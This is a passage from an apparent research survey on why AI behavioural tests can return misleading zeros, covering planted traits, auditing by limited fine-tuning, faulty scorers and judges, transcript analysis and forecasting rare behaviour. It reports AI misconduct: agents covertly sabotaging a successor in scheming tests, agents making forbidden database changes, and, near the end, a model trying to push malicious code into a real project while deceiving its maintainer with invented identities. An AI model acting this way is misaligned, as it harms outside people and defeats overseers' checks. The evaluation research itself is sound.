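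An evaluator usually won't know which note to include, and the new auditing method is meant for that situation. It trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets the training adjust only a small, randomly chosen share of the model's adjustable parameters. A model that already has the habit in some narrow context should learn to show it everywhere with less training than one that does not. The measure is a ratio:

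R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after unrestricted training)

When 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters were adjustable, most models with a planted habit learned that habit much faster than their controls did. The method also distinguished Qwen3-14B from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the earlier check, even though the training examples were related to each hidden behaviour rather than exact matches.

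That is promising for cases where nobody can guess the right opportunity. But those seven models had passed because they showed their behaviour plainly when triggered, so the result may not extend to subtler habits. The evaluator also has to suspect a particular behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives a false positive or misses a hidden habit.

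### Five characters to check a scoring guide

A planted trait can test the scorer as well as the tasks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, checked their rubric, or scoring guide, for emotional-support conversations by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 five different sets of instructions. These told it to be an ideal listener, to refuse to help and refer the user to a crisis line, to agree enthusiastically with everything, to recite facts without warmth, or to always give a list of advice. Each version went through ten conversations, and the same model scored them on seven qualities, at a cost of $1.47 for the whole check.

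The ideal listener came first on all seven qualities, but this proves little because its instructions were to excel at them. Thirteen of 16 predictions about how the versions would compare on particular qualities were correct, which is better evidence. For accurately reflecting the user's feelings, for instance, the enthusiastic version scored 8.5 out of 10, the advice-giver 5.4 and the fact-reciter 2.4.

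All three failed predictions concerned the version that refused. It never gave advice of its own, so it should have scored well for restraint in giving advice, but it got 2.0. Huang and colleagues count this in the rubric's favour because the rubric penalises hasty referrals that seem to brush the user off. Their explanation fits the rubric's wording, but it came after the result. The check can never count against a rubric if failed predictions are taken to support it as well as confirmed ones. A general impression of poor quality might also have lowered all the refusing version's scores.

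The enthusiastic version's restraint score is also puzzling. Its instructions told it to give advice on every turn without restraint, yet it scored 7.0, while the advice-giver scored 2.4. Either it did not give much advice, in which case the planting failed, or it did and the scorer overlooked it. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but counting the pieces of advice in the ten conversations could settle it.

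### Tasks that never name the trait

The disagreeable negotiators' instructions almost told them what to do in the task. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding a planted trait among hundreds of details about an invented person. The agent reads these details and then acts for that person. For example, one detail might be that the person is vegan, and the agent then has to order a meal. The task never mentions veganism, but the agent can find out what each dish contains. A program checks the order.

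Before writing a task, the researchers pair the trait with a contrasting value that should lead to the opposite choice. If vegans and meat-eaters would choose the same dish, the task is useless. Reviewers also check whether an agent could pass without using the profile. In one questionnaire, the agent answers three questions, each offering two vegan dishes and two with meat, so an agent that picks at random has a 12.5 per cent chance of passing. A model that tends to choose plant-based dishes anyway would pass more often. Running the task without the trait, as Fonseca and colleagues did with their placebo, is the direct way to detect this.

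The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. The best models acted in line with the trait in up to 84.7 per cent of tasks, so current models can act on a planted trait without a reminder. The same profiles and errands also appeared as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. Depending on the model, it succeeded in all four forms for only 37.9 to 64.3 per cent of these errands.

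The paper treats that drop as a sign of fragility across settings, but some drop is inevitable with four chances to fail. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of success in each form would succeed in all four only 41 per cent of the time. To show that the setting matters, the researchers would need to compare the failures with those from four runs in the same form.

### How far a planted trait can stand in for a real one

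Planted traits are often stronger than natural ones. Few real agents are as openly hostile as one whose instructions call it very unkind, cold and harsh. A test that misses a strong planted trait will probably also miss a weaker one of the same kind, so failing the check is strong evidence against the test, but a test that passes might still miss weaker traits. Evaluators can reduce this problem by planting weaker versions, but they should measure the strength of each version instead of relying on the wording, since Bin Tareaf's nine verbal levels produced almost no spread in one model.

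Training has the opposite weakness, because it can install a habit that is narrower than a natural trait. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave in response to eight phrasings of the same cue, and to behave well when they had no special instructions. A generally careless agent would probably show its carelessness in many more situations, so a test that misses the narrow habit might still catch ordinary carelessness. Evaluators should try phrasings of the cue that were not used in training to learn how narrow the habit is.

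Models with a known natural fault avoid both problems. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reliably produces replies that sound distressed, but only after several turns of conversation. A suite of single questions would probably miss this, so the model makes a good positive control for any test of that behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts. With 5 per cent of the parameters adjustable, however, their ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. The comparison is suggestive, but safety training may have made those two behaviours harder to learn.

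Finding a planted trait, even a realistic one, shows only that the test's tasks bring out that trait. If the reckless office agent deletes folders during the test, the company still does not know whether the suite would reveal an agent that is careful with files but reckless with payments.

The choice of scorer also limits the conclusion. Han and colleagues measured their agents' personalities in several ways, and two of the measures gave different results on a task in which agents had to agree on which artworks to save from a fire. A classifier that used only the agents' language separated high and low levels of a trait less well on this task than in small talk. A judging model that was given the context separated them clearly in both. Someone who had validated the classifier on small talk and then used it on the artwork task would have underestimated how differently the agents were behaving.

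## Behaviour that happens but is not counted

The classifier in the artwork task understated a real difference. A scorer can also miss a behaviour entirely, which produces the same score of zero as a test that never gave the model the opportunity. When the scorer missed the behaviour, though, the transcripts often still contain good evidence of it, and evaluators can rescore the same runs.

### Objections that a detector did not count

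In experiments published in July 2026, researchers adapted a well-known scheming test in which a security agent learns that its operators will switch it from defence to attack. The agent has two reasons to act, to keep its own goal and to protect other people from harm, so the researchers wrote four versions of the scenario to separate these reasons.

| | The change would do harm | The change is harmless |
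|---|---|---|
| The agent's own goal is under threat | The original scenario | The agent gets a harmless new job |
| The agent keeps its goal | A harmful successor joins it | Neutral control |

The version with the harmful successor matters most because an agent that acts in it has no goal of its own to protect. An agent that acts only when its own goal is at risk, by contrast, seems to be protecting itself.

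The usual detector for this test counts covert acts, such as secretly sabotaging the successor. It recorded a response in only 12 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's runs with the harmful successor, which made the model look almost indifferent. The researchers then built a classifier that read the transcripts of 1,005 runs and labelled each one covert, open or none. An open response meant the agent objected through legitimate channels, for example by recommending against deployment in its report. The table gives the results for the harmful successor.

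| Model | Runs | Covert or open response | Percentage points the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 100% | 88 |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 79% | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 87% | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 84% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 91% | −9 |

All six models responded in at least 79 per cent of runs, so they differed much more in how they responded than in whether they did. The researchers had nearly dropped Minimax from the study as inactive, because the detector found responses in only 8, 3, 0 and 0 per cent of its runs across the four versions. With the missed responses included, the rates are 90, 62, 79 and 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is for the neutral control, which suggests that the classifier did not find responses everywhere.

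The detector's 12 per cent for Opus correctly measures how often the model acts in secret. The mistake was to treat it as a measure of whether the model reacted at all. A fixed correction could not solve this, because the detector missed 6 percentage points of Opus's responses in the original scenario and 88 with the harmful successor. The researchers call Opus the most principled model in the set, a description that fits its open objections but leaves out the seven or so runs in which it acted covertly.

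Some groups are small. With 11 runs, DeepSeek-R1's true response rate could be anywhere from 62 to 98 per cent. The researchers also dropped runs that timed out, which were spread unevenly across versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 60 runs in each harmless version but only 23 and 24 in the harmful ones. If responding affected how long a run took, the rate calculated from the remaining runs would be biased.

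To check the classifier, one person labelled 35 transcripts that had not been used to develop it, and the classifier agreed with every label. Only 11 of these contained no response, so the classifier could still mislabel up to about 24 per cent of runs without a response as having one. Even that error rate would not explain the result for Opus, because if just six of its 60 runs had lacked a response, the classifier would almost certainly have labelled at least one of them "none". But with only one annotator, the check cannot show whether a second reader would distinguish a mild caveat from an objection in the same way.

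### An empty file scored as a violation

The same project also produced the opposite error. OpenAI's o1 appeared to break the rules 40 percentage points more often when it believed it was in real use than when it believed it was being tested, by far the largest difference in the project.

The researchers read the transcripts before building on the result. Some scenarios began with an output file that contained only an empty list. On the model's first turn, when it was only reading files, the scorer opened this file, found the required items missing and recorded a covert violation. One violation marked the whole run, whatever the model did later. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. After the correction, o1's difference fell to zero, and the project's remaining results matched the near-zero rates of scheming in other studies.

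The bug counted reading a file before writing to it, a harmless habit, as a violation. This did not in itself favour either condition, but if the habit had been more common in one of them, even by chance, the difference would have looked like scheming. A colleague found a related fault in a scorer that treated every reordering of a list of emails as covert, even when the model did it openly. Every model scored 100 per cent, so the scores were no use for comparing them.

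### Was the prompt there, or the trait?

Evaluators can also disagree about what a scorer should detect. Suppose an evaluator collects ten replies from a chatbot told to flatter users, then ten more without the instruction. Six of the first ten contain flattery and none of the second ten do. One scorer flags all ten instructed replies because it detects traces of the instruction in their wording. Another flags only the six that flatter. The first scorer is right about all 20 replies if the aim is to detect the instruction, but about only 16 if the aim is to detect flattery. The second is right about 16 and 20, respectively.

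In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) calls the first target exposure and the second manifestation. The study used 720 replies from three models, half written under prompts to flatter users, foster dependence or invent shared memories. The prompted trait appeared in only 61.4 per cent of those replies. Shin compared a small model built for auditing with a leading language model acting as judge. Each score below is the chance that a scorer ranks a random positive reply above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

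| Scorer | Exposure | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Small auditing model | 0.804 | 0.690 |
| Judge, answering yes or no | 0.718 | 0.811 |
| Judge, giving a degree of confidence | 0.834 | 0.958 |

When the judge could answer only yes or no, which scorer did better depended on the target. When it gave a degree of confidence, the judge did better on both targets, though its lead on exposure was small enough that it could be due to chance. Changing the target still changed the gap between the two scorers by about 0.2 in every format Shin tried.

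Shin asked the judge a yes-or-no question about manifestation, even when scoring its answers against exposure. A scorer that reproduced the manifestation labels perfectly would get only about 0.80 on exposure, because it would correctly answer "no" for prompted replies that lacked the trait. The judge therefore lost some marks for correct answers. Its lead on manifestation is also uncertain, because another automatic judge supplied those labels and the two may miss the same things. Shin says human labels are the necessary next step.

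The distinction matters when evaluators check a test by planting a trait in a model. If they count every reply from that model as an example of the trait, even a perfect scorer will seem to miss the trait in replies where it did not appear.

### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Many developers have a language model read each transcript and decide whether the agent behaved well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and shop customers. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it, the conversation ends politely, and the model judging the transcript passes the agent.

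The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 per cent. That scoring compares the final database with the correct one. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, and the agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 of them. The judge passed all 11, and a stronger judge passed six of them. With the policy document in its prompt, the stronger judge failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

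Im also tried a simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. It caught all 11, as it was bound to, because the 11 included only conversations where a change occurred and the task called for none. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of these, the basic judge caught between 6 and 9 depending on what it could read, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40.

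A judge may also notice a fault and have nowhere to record it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but a human reader found 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's confirmation or the contents of the cart. The scoring guide covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check.

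Evaluators can sometimes correct for an imperfect scorer with a formula from medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes. If a scorer with perfect specificity catches one defect in five and reports a rate of 10 per cent, the true rate is about 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this correction breaks down when the reported rate is zero. The gate's sensitivity is the more basic problem. If the gate were known to catch one defective conversation in five, finding no flags in 100 conversations would still limit the defective share to about 15 per cent. But this gate could not flag most of these defects. When sensitivity is zero and specificity is perfect, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero.

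### Finding out which kind of zero it is

To find out why a run scored zero, an evaluator can look in the transcript for the point where the model faced the relevant choice. If there is none, the task offered no opportunity. Otherwise, the evaluator should write down what the model did there before checking how it was scored. If the model objected in its final report but was scored "no response", the fault is in the scorer. If the model carried on with routine work, its written reasoning may show whether it noticed the option, as in AM-BENCH.

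Simple counts can show which transcripts to read first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. About 30 per cent of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95 per cent of the model's messages were refusals, typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. The scoring recorded these attempts as failures, so the institute could not tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

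Searching for set phrases would miss refusals that are worded differently. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts runs into four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal, with a separate grade for an agent that avoids the task without saying so. It also suggests adding an "other" category, which can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to define. The detector of covert acts had no such category for open objections.

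Reading the logs may show that the task or its marking was at fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Im used. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, so the agents had averaged under 2 per cent on the flawed tasks. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, which made it more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

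Grading can reverse the meaning of a result. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which agents were told to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. Agents that followed the instructions therefore scored lower than agents that ignored them.

### How many transcripts to label by hand

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many transcripts such checks require. If 5 per cent of transcripts contain a fault and a human reader spots it 80 per cent of the time, each transcript has a 4 per cent chance of producing a finding. The chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is then 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5 per cent. Finding nothing in 75 transcripts therefore rules out a fault rate of 5 per cent or more with about 95 per cent confidence. An automatic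 scanner that spots only half of the faults needs about 120 transcripts to do the same.

Measuring how many cases a scorer misses takes far more work, because only transcripts that contain the behaviour can be used. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has the behaviour. They struggled to reach 100 even after choosing many transcripts flagged by their scanners, which looked for four kinds of benchmark flaw. The scanners caught between 17 and 93 per cent of the cases that human readers confirmed, depending on the flaw and the model doing the scanning. By the 100-case standard, the 35 labelled transcripts in the scheming project were enough to expose a very large error but too few to measure the new classifier's miss rate.

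The readers also need to see some runs that the scorer did not flag, or they will find its false alarms but none of the cases it missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scorer's output from the readers, which Mohl and colleagues did not do in their final test. The readers also need the full record, including tool calls. In a study that Shin describes, nine people judged from the text alone whether an AI system had done what it said, and they agreed little more than chance would predict. Only a tenth reader, who also checked the log of tool calls, came close to the true rate.

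Human labels are also open to dispute. Im's two annotators agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 65 per cent of conversations, and in 74 per cent after they met to settle the criteria. When careful readers differ this much, a scorer's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the scorer is wrong.

A check can also go out of date. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) took code written by eight versions of a programming agent and compared the verdicts of three automatic judges with the results of running it. The judges passed failed attempts more often for versions that really solved more problems (rank correlation 0.94). A scorer validated on last year's agents may therefore miss more of the failures of this year's agents.

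## Records of agents at work: what ordinary tasks reveal and leave out

Benchmark developers have published hundreds of thousands of transcripts, which can expose a faulty scorer. Some researchers now also search them for traits instead of building a situation to test each one. Most of the tasks contain no planted temptation, so what agents do in them is less likely to be a response to a cue, but nobody designed the tasks to give every trait an opportunity to show.

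### Six habits in the records of 80 models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 trajectories (records of agents' runs) from 21 public benchmarks. They removed short, incomplete and otherwise unsuitable runs, then sampled at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness (the program that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs, about 8 per cent, from 80 models and 12 categories of task, such as software engineering, customer dialogue and research. The runs are attempts at benchmark tasks rather than work for customers, although the researchers describe them as "in the wild".

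The researchers described each run with 318 features. For 211 of these, a language model labelled every step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, and the features record how often each label occurs and which tends to follow which. The other 107 mostly measure how often the agent uses certain kinds of word. After subtracting the average effects of task and harness, the researchers applied three filters:

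- **Stability.** They split each model's runs on a task into two random halves and compared the averages. Across all models and tasks, the halves had to correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for their smaller size. This left 179 features.
- **Consistency.** A model that scores high on a feature in one category of task should also score high in others. The researchers correlated the models' averages for each pair of categories, and the mean of these correlations had to be at least 0.3. This left 118.
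- **Discriminability.** At least 10 per cent of the variation among runs had to lie between models rather than between runs of the same model. This left 79.

They then used factor analysis, which looks for features that rise and fall together, to reduce the 79 features to six factors.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
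| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "all" and "never" |

Some of these names are misleading. Newer models score much lower on the "responsible" factor (a correlation of −0.68 with release date), but the lower scores mean that they write less as if working alongside the reader, not that they take less care.

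The factors correlated only weakly with how the models described themselves on a questionnaire about the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.11. Self-reported conscientiousness, for example, should go with being planful, but the correlation was 0.12, well below the 0.3 or so usual in people.

Poor labelling might explain part of this. One person labelled 56 of the steps, and their agreement with the labelling model was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling errors could hide a real link between planning and self-reported conscientiousness, but they cannot explain the weak results for the "responsible" and "energetic" factors, which depend only on the agents' words.

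### A trait that only a few tasks call for

The consistency filter suits the researchers' purpose of finding habits that a model shows in many kinds of work. But a trait that matters in only a few kinds of task will probably fail the filter, however strongly models differ in it. The researchers did not test this, but it follows from their method.

Suppose caution affects behaviour in two of the 12 categories, and models rank almost the same way in both, with a correlation of 0.9. In the other ten categories the feature varies only by chance. Only one of the 66 possible pairs of categories contains both relevant ones, so the mean correlation is about 0.9 divided by 66, or 0.014, far below the required 0.3. At the same correlation of 0.9, caution would have to affect behaviour in at least eight of the 12 categories for the feature to pass.

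If the behaviour never occurred in the other ten categories, the correlations there could be undefined and drop out of the average, so caution might pass. But it would probably fail on discriminability. If one run in six calls for caution, differences between models account for only about a sixth as much of the variation across all runs as they do in those runs. They would have to account for 60 per cent in those runs to reach 10 per cent overall, and the highest overall figure among the 79 surviving features was 49 per cent, for the use of "we".

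The analysis was also unlikely to detect caution, because its features use ten broad labels, none of which distinguishes irreversible steps from reversible ones. Deleting a database and renaming a file are both labelled "executing". The absence of caution from the six factors is therefore not evidence that models are equally cautious, or that caution is unstable.

The study's own checks show that some of its results depend on the mixture of tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one task category each time. Without the science tasks, nine of the 31 surviving features based on step labels no longer passed. Without the dialogue tasks, the "absolutist" factor had no counterpart. The "planful" and "deliberate" factors reappeared every time, so the evidence for them is much stronger.

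### Everyday errands and bug fixes

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording when a behaviour had no occasion to occur. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, did this with 18 models and 86 everyday tasks, such as limiting a child's tablet use. They made new records, with another language model playing the user. Each run was labelled on 23 questions, including when the agent asks the user for information and what it does when the user's requirements conflict.

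A judging model could also answer "not applicable", and the published charts leave those cases out. If a user's requirements never conflict, the run provides no evidence of how the agent handles conflicts. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues used frequency features, in which a run that never called for a behaviour looks the same as one in which the agent avoided it.

The differences that remained were large. When requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, whereas Qwen and Google models more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. The profiles also carried over to new tasks. A profile built from a tenth of the tasks most closely matched the same model's profile on the remaining tasks 80 per cent of the time, and a profile from the same model family 99 per cent of the time.

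Song and colleagues chose their 23 questions partly by removing any whose differences did not recur across tasks, so a trait that shows only in one kind of task would have been hard to find. The agents could search the web, run code, ask the user questions and submit an answer, which gave them few ways to do lasting harm.

The largest set of usable records comes from programming. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 attempts to fix real software faults, made by 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and whose success rates differed by at most one percentage point. In 58 of these pairs, the two agents still differed clearly on at least three of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions and the number of tests they ran. When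 the researchers split a single agent's runs in half and compared the halves, they found differences on that scale less than 1 per cent of the time.

The researchers could also identify agents by their working style. They built a profile of each of 111 agents from half of the code repositories, then looked for the closest profile from the other half. They found the right agent 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for guessing. Some agents had attempted different tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart. But in a smaller comparison, 16 agents attempted the same tasks in five programming languages, and matching across languages succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing.

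These profiles describe the whole set-up, not just the model. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37 per cent of its edits with the built-in editing tool in one harness and 92 per cent in another. Opus 4.8 inspected its work after the last change in 13 per cent of runs at the lowest reasoning effort tested and in 67 per cent at the highest. An evaluator who saw only the lowest setting might call the model careless.

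All these tasks call for searching, reading, editing and testing code, so each run gives the agent a chance to show how it does those things. That helps explain why the profiles are so consistent. It also limits what the profiles cover, because a record of bug fixes contains little about how an agent would treat a customer or handle a payment.

### Do models have stable traits to miss?

Some research casts doubt on whether models have any stable traits for a test to miss. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality questionnaire and a set of risk-taking tests, and compared the models' answers with people's.

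The questionnaire contains opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. If a model answers 4 to both, half the difference between its answers is 0, so the pair shows no leaning towards anxiety or calm. The average of its answers is 1 point above the middle of the scale, and that gap measures how far the model leans towards agreeing with any statement.

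Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of statement agreed less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people.

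Tests that ask for decisions had the same weakness. A model that tends to pick whichever gamble is labelled B will look risk-seeking if B is always the risky one. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, models appeared less consistent on those with a larger share of reversed items (correlation −0.95).

This is strong evidence against the published personality profiles of language models, but weaker evidence against traits in general, a question Meyer and colleagues leave open. Their percentages describe differences between models, so if all 56 had similar levels of anxiety, most of the remaining variation would come from response bias even if each model's level were perfectly stable. The biases were stable within a model, especially within one type of test, so the models did have some lasting characteristic, but not the one the questionnaire was meant to measure.

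Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Twelve models answered questionnaires and then did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 per cent of its links in the human direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion.

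Most of the models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly in these results. The behaviour could still have been stable, since a model could give in to users in every conversation and still describe itself wrongly. The choice of tasks may also explain why some self-descriptions didn't predict behaviour. A model's agreeableness might affect how it delivers bad news but not whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma, much as planted disagreeableness changed bargaining more than coding.

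Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActTraitBench* that an expected trait may seem absent either because a model fails to turn its personality into behaviour or because the task gives the trait little opportunity to show. They therefore tried each scenario on people first. Participants made a decision, such as how many points to allocate, explained it, and completed a personality questionnaire. If the decisions did not correlate with the matching trait, the researchers rewrote or replaced the scenario. After three rounds they had 11 scenarios, each tested on 47 or 94 people, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54.

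They then compared 14 models' self-reports with their decisions by averaging the squared difference between the two scores, both on scales from 1 to 5. People had a gap of 0.445, and 11 of the models had a larger one, up to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 rated its own neuroticism at 1.08, almost the minimum, but its decisions scored 3.39. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had the smallest gap, 0.189, but most of its scores on both measures were close to the middle of the scale. Yang and colleagues rightly do not count this as consistency, because two scores that both stay near the middle cannot differ by much.

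Because the trait had correlated with people's decisions in these scenarios, irrelevant tasks are a less likely explanation for the gaps. This is only a partial safeguard, because a correlation of 0.21 means that even among people the trait explains about 4 per cent of the variation in decisions, and choosing scenarios by their correlations tends to make those correlations look stronger than they are. A scenario that gives a person a reason to act may also give a model none. For example, someone who dislikes crowds has a reason to turn down a party invitation, but a language model would not have to attend the party.

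The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Models' questionnaire answers reveal little about lasting traits, while records of their work show habits stable enough to identify a model on tasks it has not yet attempted. The bias that Meyer and colleagues found affects how models choose points on a scale, so it cannot explain habits in work such as editing files. Song and colleagues also found that instructions barely changed some habits. Telling Gemma 4 31B to use decorative symbols extensively raised the rate from 17 to 98 per cent, but telling it to cite sources throughout an answer raised the rate only from 4 to 7 per cent.

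So models have stable traits that a test could miss. It remains uncertain whether traits such as caution or honesty are as stable as the habit of stating a plan, because the existing records contain far more occasions for planning than for caution or honesty.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Some behaviour is missing from records only because it is rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* sets out a way to estimate how often such behaviour occurs before anyone has seen it. The researchers estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, rather than checking whether it did. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful answer, so even a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of producing that answer provides information.

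The method relies on a regular pattern among the most dangerous prompts. Write p for the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour, and define its score as

ψ = −log(−log p)

so that a higher score means a riskier prompt. Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

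Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it will fall by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have recorded nothing.

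The researchers tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores and not just the highest, underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time.

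All of this assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in later use come from the same distribution. In a suite of office tasks with no irreversible step, the probability of a reckless deletion is exactly zero for every task, so every score is minus infinity and there is no line to extrapolate.

A less obvious failure occurs when the relevant situation exists but the sample misses it. Suppose one job in 50,000 gives an agent access to a live customer database. A test of 1,000 jobs has about a 2 per cent chance of including one, so the ten highest scores almost certainly come from other kinds of job. The line may fit those ten scores well and still fail to predict how the agent would behave with the database, which it would meet about 20 times in a million jobs. Like an upper bound calculated from a clean run, the forecast applies only to the mixture of situations the evaluator sampled.

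### A test with the internet switched on

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test that gave agents an opportunity many tests leave out, which was to use the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately allows this in its cyber tests and disables some safety filters. The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

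In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. Out-Law reports that the institute said it had not previously seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. The technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models took part and that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of the runs.

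If the institute had cut the internet connection, the test would have recorded no acts against outsiders, because the same agents would have had no way to commit them. That result would have been as uninformative as the zeros from the office tasks.

Like Anthropic's blackmail study, the incident shows that a model can behave this way unasked, but not how often. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this figure combines seven models on two exercises that called for hacking, with safeguards off. Customers use these models with safeguards on, and mostly for work other than hacking.

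A developer can search old records for similar cases. Anthropic did so after four other incidents in which a faulty set-up had connected Claude to the internet although the instructions said it was offline. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence that the problem was not widespread in those records, but it is weaker evidence of restraint, because an agent that never had a working connection could not have reached anyone.

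The agent in the UK incident might have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In August 2026, according to Axios, the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

A model that knowingly deceives a stranger has a different fault from one that mistakes a stranger for a character in an exercise, though either could do harm. To tell which fault the incident shows, an evaluator can replay the scenario in a sealed copy, with and without a plain statement that the maintainer is a real person outside the exercise. If the statement makes attacks rarer, misunderstanding explains at least some of them. If it makes no difference, misunderstanding is less likely to be the explanation, though the model may have read the statement as part of the exercise.

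## Designing and reporting a test so that a low score means something

A replay of the UK incident would change one fact in a situation that has already provoked the behaviour. Evaluators usually have no incident to start from and must build the situation themselves. For example, a company might want to know whether its coding agent reports its own mistakes without being asked.

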